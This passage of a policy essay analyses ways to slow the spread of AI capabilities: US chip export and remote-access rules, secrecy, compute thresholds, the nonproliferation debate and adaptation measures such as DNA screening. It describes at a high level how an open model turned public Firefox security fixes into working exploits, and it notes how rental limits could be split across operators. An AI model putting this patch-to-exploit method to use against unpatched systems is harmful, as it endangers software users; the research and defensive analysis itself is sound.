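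A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the September accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Two months earlier, in private talks in Chengdu, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to The Straits Times. They said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. Chinese policy encourages distillation in manufacturing but doesn't tell companies to use American models for it. Chinese developers have since asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organized collection of its answers.

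## What can policies aimed at the spread of capabilities achieve?

Restricting access to a model controls only that model. A government can instead try to slow all followers by making it harder for them to get chips or learn new methods, or it can assume that they will catch up and prepare for the consequences. A policy can achieve one of these goals without contributing to the other.

How well a government can slow the spread of AI capabilities depends on which capabilities it targets. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A policy with a frontier target tries to limit who can build the best models of the day. Those models get more expensive to train over time, so few organizations can compete. A policy with a fixed-capability target tries to keep a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack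 the power grid, away from people who would misuse it. That gets harder every year because training a model with any given ability keeps getting cheaper (the access effect).

### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, with varying strictness. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). At the end of May it tightened the rules for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Until then, a subsidiary in a country like Malaysia could in principle buy chips that its parent company could not, according to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*.

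Chinese developers could also rent chips in foreign data centers, so on 16 November the department introduced a rule to address this. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data center, anywhere, that gives a company based in China or another restricted country more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also cover chips already installed if a data center later starts renting them to such a company. Data centers that were already renting chips to such companies have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is based in the US.

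The limit on renting is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed DeepSeek reported for its similar chips, these 750 chips would take about five months to pretrain V3 and more than 12 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but only about eight days to do all of R1's reasoning training.

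The limit therefore rules out renting a frontier-scale cluster without a licence, but allows a good deal of post-training. It may also allow experiments, which accounted for most of the research compute at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied. The rule adds up capacity across data centers only if they share computing resources or workloads, so a company could apparently rent smaller amounts of capacity from several unconnected operators and run separate experiments at each.

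### How much can chip controls slow a follower?

Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If a follower lost a quarter of its compute, its lag would grow by

$$\frac{\ln(1/0.75)}{\ln g}\ \text{years}$$

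where g is the factor by which its effective compute grows each year. The added lag is about two months if g is 6, and one month if g is 24. The leading Chinese developers may well depend on rented chips more than the average company does. If they lost half their compute, the lag would grow by roughly two and a half to four and a half months. They could also make up part of the loss with domestic chips or licensed imports.

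Controls have a larger effect if they slow the growth of a follower's compute year after year. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows 24-fold a year and the follower's only 12-fold, because the follower can't add chips as fast. A threefold gap becomes sixfold after one year and twelvefold after two, and the follower's lag rises from about five months to a year. In this case, how long the controls last matters more than any single loophole.

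It is still unclear how effective chip export controls are. Four years after the first controls, the best Chinese open-weight models trail the leaders by only a few months on most general indexes. But Chinese companies could rent chips abroad for most of that time, and some apparently got chips they weren't supposed to have. Singh reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US bars from export to China. If DePue is right, these companies got this close under leaky controls, so their progress is little evidence of how well tight controls would work.

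Chinese developers have far less compute than the leading American companies, and DeepSeek worked hard to use less of it. Some of that shortage comes from having less money, so the export controls didn't cause all of it. Nobody knows how far ahead or behind Chinese models would be if their developers had been free to buy any chip since 2022.

Enforcement also depends on diplomacy. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that since 2024 the Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with China. The new rule came out on the day Trump left to meet Xi Jinping. Officials have discretion over many of the licences under the rule, so a change in relations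 could loosen the controls even if the text stays the same.

### Keeping new methods secret

No government can recall the transformer, or the details of DeepSeek-V3. Leaders can still withhold the methods they have developed since, and the equation for lags gives a simple limit on what they gain. If the leader's methods become a times as efficient each year, and each new method stays secret for d years, the leader's advantage at any moment is a factor of a^d. A follower that learns each method only when the secret gets out therefore has an added lag of

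$$\frac{\ln a^{d}}{\ln g}=d\,\frac{\ln a}{\ln g}$$

With methods improving sixfold a year (a = 6) and secrets lasting six months, secrecy adds six months to a follower's lag if the follower's growth comes only from better methods (g = 6). It adds about three and a half months if the follower's computing budget also grows fourfold a year (g = 24). As long as g is at least as large as a, secrecy can't delay a follower by more than the life of the secret. The delay is shorter for a follower that finds methods of its own.

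Governments can do little to lengthen that life in an open job market, because researchers take what they know to their next employer. But governments can help companies guard against theft. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, would also have controlled exports of the weights of some advanced models. The Commerce Department never enforced the rule, and the November rule removed it, including the control on weights.

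Secrecy can also hinder preparation. Software makers and health agencies need to know which dangerous abilities are coming and roughly when. A developer can publish its test results without its methods, but rivals can still learn from the results that the goal is reachable, which seems to have helped the developers that followed GPT-3 and o1. Warning only a few trusted organizations reduces this risk but leaves everyone else unprepared.

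### Rules triggered by training compute

Laws in California and New York define frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Training compute is a practical trigger because developers can calculate it before a run begins, whereas they can test for dangerous abilities only once they have a model. The same rough formula also works for nearly every language model, because nearly all of them are transformers.

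But compute is a poor measure of ability when methods improve quickly. By Kaplan's account, most of the 2026 Claude models were below the line. If methods improve sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today could be matched with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years, less than DeepSeek used for V3. Distillation makes the problem worse, because the teacher's compute doesn't count towards the student's total.

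Lawmakers could let regulators adjust the compute threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule had an adjustable threshold for the models it controlled, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. Lawmakers would still have to decide what should determine the threshold. If it moves with the frontier, it covers a handful of rich companies at any time, which makes sense for rules about safety testing or reporting. A threshold meant to capture models with a fixed dangerous ability has to fall as developers need less compute to reach that ability, and after a few years it would cover start-ups and university groups. It may be better to use compute only to decide which models need testing, and then base the legal duties on the test results and the developer's total resources.

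### The case for nonproliferation

Some people want to keep dangerous abilities from spreading at all. Toner considers the clearest statement of this view to be a 2025 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect AI to make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or create biological weapons. They argue that enough people would try, that existing defences can't reliably stop them, and that one success could kill thousands or even millions. Society should therefore, they conclude, keep models with these abilities out of the wrong hands.

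Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose three ways to limit the spread of capabilities. Governments would track advanced chips and restrict where they go. Developers would guard the weights of dangerous models against theft and publication. The models would have safeguards that make them less useful for an attack.

Toner accepts nearly all of the premises but thinks nonproliferation would fail as a long-term strategy. Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year. At first, inspectors need to watch only large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they have to watch anyone with a big plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. With AI, Toner writes, a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Controls would have to reach further into private life each year and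 would still work less well.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that nuclear nonproliferation has taken an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that it was enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck for training a frontier model, but not for running a small one. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* concludes that safeguards borrowed from nuclear arms control are no longer enough, because nobody can monitor a capable model that runs on local hardware.

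Supporters of nonproliferation can reasonably reply that training gets cheaper for outsiders partly because developers publish methods and weights, and small models get much of their ability from larger ones. If the leading developers everywhere stopped publishing, dangerous abilities would spread more slowly. This would have to include developers in China, so the policy would need an international agreement.

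Supporters and critics of these policies may disagree less in practice than it sounds. Toner finds that many supporters, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two, protect American models from theft and give defenders time to adapt. Toner also favours limited delays. The main disagreement is over whether to plan for when the delay ends.

### What to do in the meantime

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For cyberattacks, governments could train the operators of power and water systems, pay for new defensive tools built on the best models, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, they could stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring,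 and develop vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. Toner offers these as examples and leaves the details to specialists.

Screening DNA orders is one defence that doesn't depend on controlling any model. Companies that make custom DNA for laboratories can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. A person who gets good advice from a model still needs the material, so the check works the same way whether the advice came from a closed model, an open one or a textbook.

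*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats adaptation as a necessary complement to restrictions on AI capabilities. Its framework covers how to avoid a harmful use, defend against it and repair the damage. It calls a society's capacity to keep adapting "resilience". This capacity is more useful than any single defence when new capabilities arrive every few months.

Preparation tends to get too little money and attention. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that existing safety policies concentrate on prevention, such as capability tests and conditions for release, and neglect how institutions would respond together if prevention failed. This happens because, as in public health, whoever pays for a more robust system bears the whole cost, while the benefits go to everyone. Mengesha suggests borrowing from nuclear safety and pandemic planning,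 where organizations agree in advance who will do what and have a permanent forum for coordinating.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protection beyond aligning models and restricting access. They argue that the effects of AI will arrive at the pace of human and organizational change, which is slower than the pace of the technology.

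That last argument is reassuring about some dangers, but it is a problem for a strategy of adaptation, because slow organizations may delay the defence more than the attack. Hospitals, utilities and government agencies change slowly, and they have to do much of the adapting. A small criminal group can try a new model without a procurement process or a training program.

### Are a few months enough?

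Cybersecurity is the best test of these policies so far, because one ability appeared first in a restricted model and later in an open one. From April 2026, selected defenders could use Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. They had about five months before GLM-5.3 made similar skills available to everyone. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

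Other evidence suggests that defenders used the time. In June, 21 organizations reported about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how the browser's developers fixed an unprecedented number of hidden bugs, one of them 20 years old, with the help of Mythos and other models. Only a few months earlier, AI-written bug reports had mostly wasted the developers' time.

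Even so, an open-weight model successfully attacked Firefox that autumn. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can see a security fix, and where the flaw is, before the update reaches users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether the model, GLM-5.3, could take advantage of this. They gave it only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. It produced a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. They allowed up to 48 hours for each version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

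An amateur would have found this harder than the $1,000 price of each attack suggests. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and a realistic environment to run them in. A similar effort against Google's Chrome cost about as much and failed. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it, and Mozilla's fix on 27 October should make later attacks more difficult. But the researchers did not trigger any provider's safeguards, and newer open models may do better.

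Real attackers have started to work this way. In November, Google described a system that compared website software before and after security fixes, wrote attacks and launched them at sites that had not yet updated. Google's researchers said they had not seen attackers use AI to find flaws and break in without human involvement before, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. Keeping source code private offers only partial protection. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview produced complete attacks from 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose code is not public.

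Defenders therefore face two deadlines. They have months to find and fix the old flaws that a new model can discover, and a well-staffed software maker can get a lot done in that time. Once the ability is widely available, they have only a day or two between publishing each fix and facing an attack based on it. Fixing more flaws also adds to the danger for a while, because each of the thousands of new fixes gives attackers a clue they can use until users install it.

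Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. Suppose that developers publish fixes evenly through the week and users install each update at once. If an attacker needs two days to turn a published fix into an attack, five out of seven flaws can be exploited before the update arrives. With daily updates, none can. In practice, fixes often wait longer for testing and many users put off installing them, so the exposure is greater.

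Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they can ship them, and move them from test versions to the final release faster. A software maker could adopt both practices within a few months, and they would keep working after an AI ability had spread. The months before it spreads are probably better spent on changes like these than on searching for old flaws alone.

### When the attacker has the advantage

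Faster updates work because software can be fixed. Defenders can do much less about some other harms. Taking down a fake sexual image doesn't undo the harm to the person whose face appears in it. If an attacker succeeds even once in releasing a new pathogen, a vaccine has to be developed, manufactured and given to millions of people while the disease spreads.

Even in cybersecurity, defenders have to protect every system. If an organization updates 99% of its 10,000 machines, 100 are still open to attack, and some old equipment can't be updated at all. Defenders with access to the best models have an advantage over attackers with weaker ones, but Toner considers this advantage only one part of a strategy because it helps only in some cases, and only to some extent.

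Toner also admits that adaptation could fail. Someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Several dangers could arrive at once, along with economic and political upheaval. Toner doesn't extend the argument to AI systems that escape human control, because society has no experience of adapting to that.

These limits strengthen the case for slowing the spread of abilities that defenders can't keep up with. Slowing works best when an ability needs a frontier-scale training run, because chips are scarce and few companies can afford such a run. When a small model is enough, as it may be for some specialized biological tools, slowing works least well, and controls on physical materials, such as DNA screening, are likely to do more than controls on AI.

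### How a shared architecture affects each policy

| Policy | What it acts on | What a shared architecture does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls and limits on renting | Compute | Most developers need similar chips, so one set of controls affects them all. But published methods let followers do more with the chips they have. |
| Secrecy about new methods | Knowledge | Followers already have the common base and lack only the latest improvements. Secrecy can't take back what is public. |
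| Compute thresholds | Legal duties for large training runs | The same formula works for nearly all language models. Shared improvements move capable models below the threshold. |
| Long-term nonproliferation | Chips, weights and use of models | More organizations can build an equivalent, so the controls have to cover more of them each year. |
| Early access for defenders and faster updates | Flaws in software | Followers may arrive sooner, which shortens the head start. The fixes work against any model. |
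| DNA screening | Physical materials | Almost nothing, because the check doesn't depend on which model gave the advice. |
| Stockpiles, vaccines and recovery plans | Damage after an attack | It may bring the need forward but doesn't make the measures less effective. |
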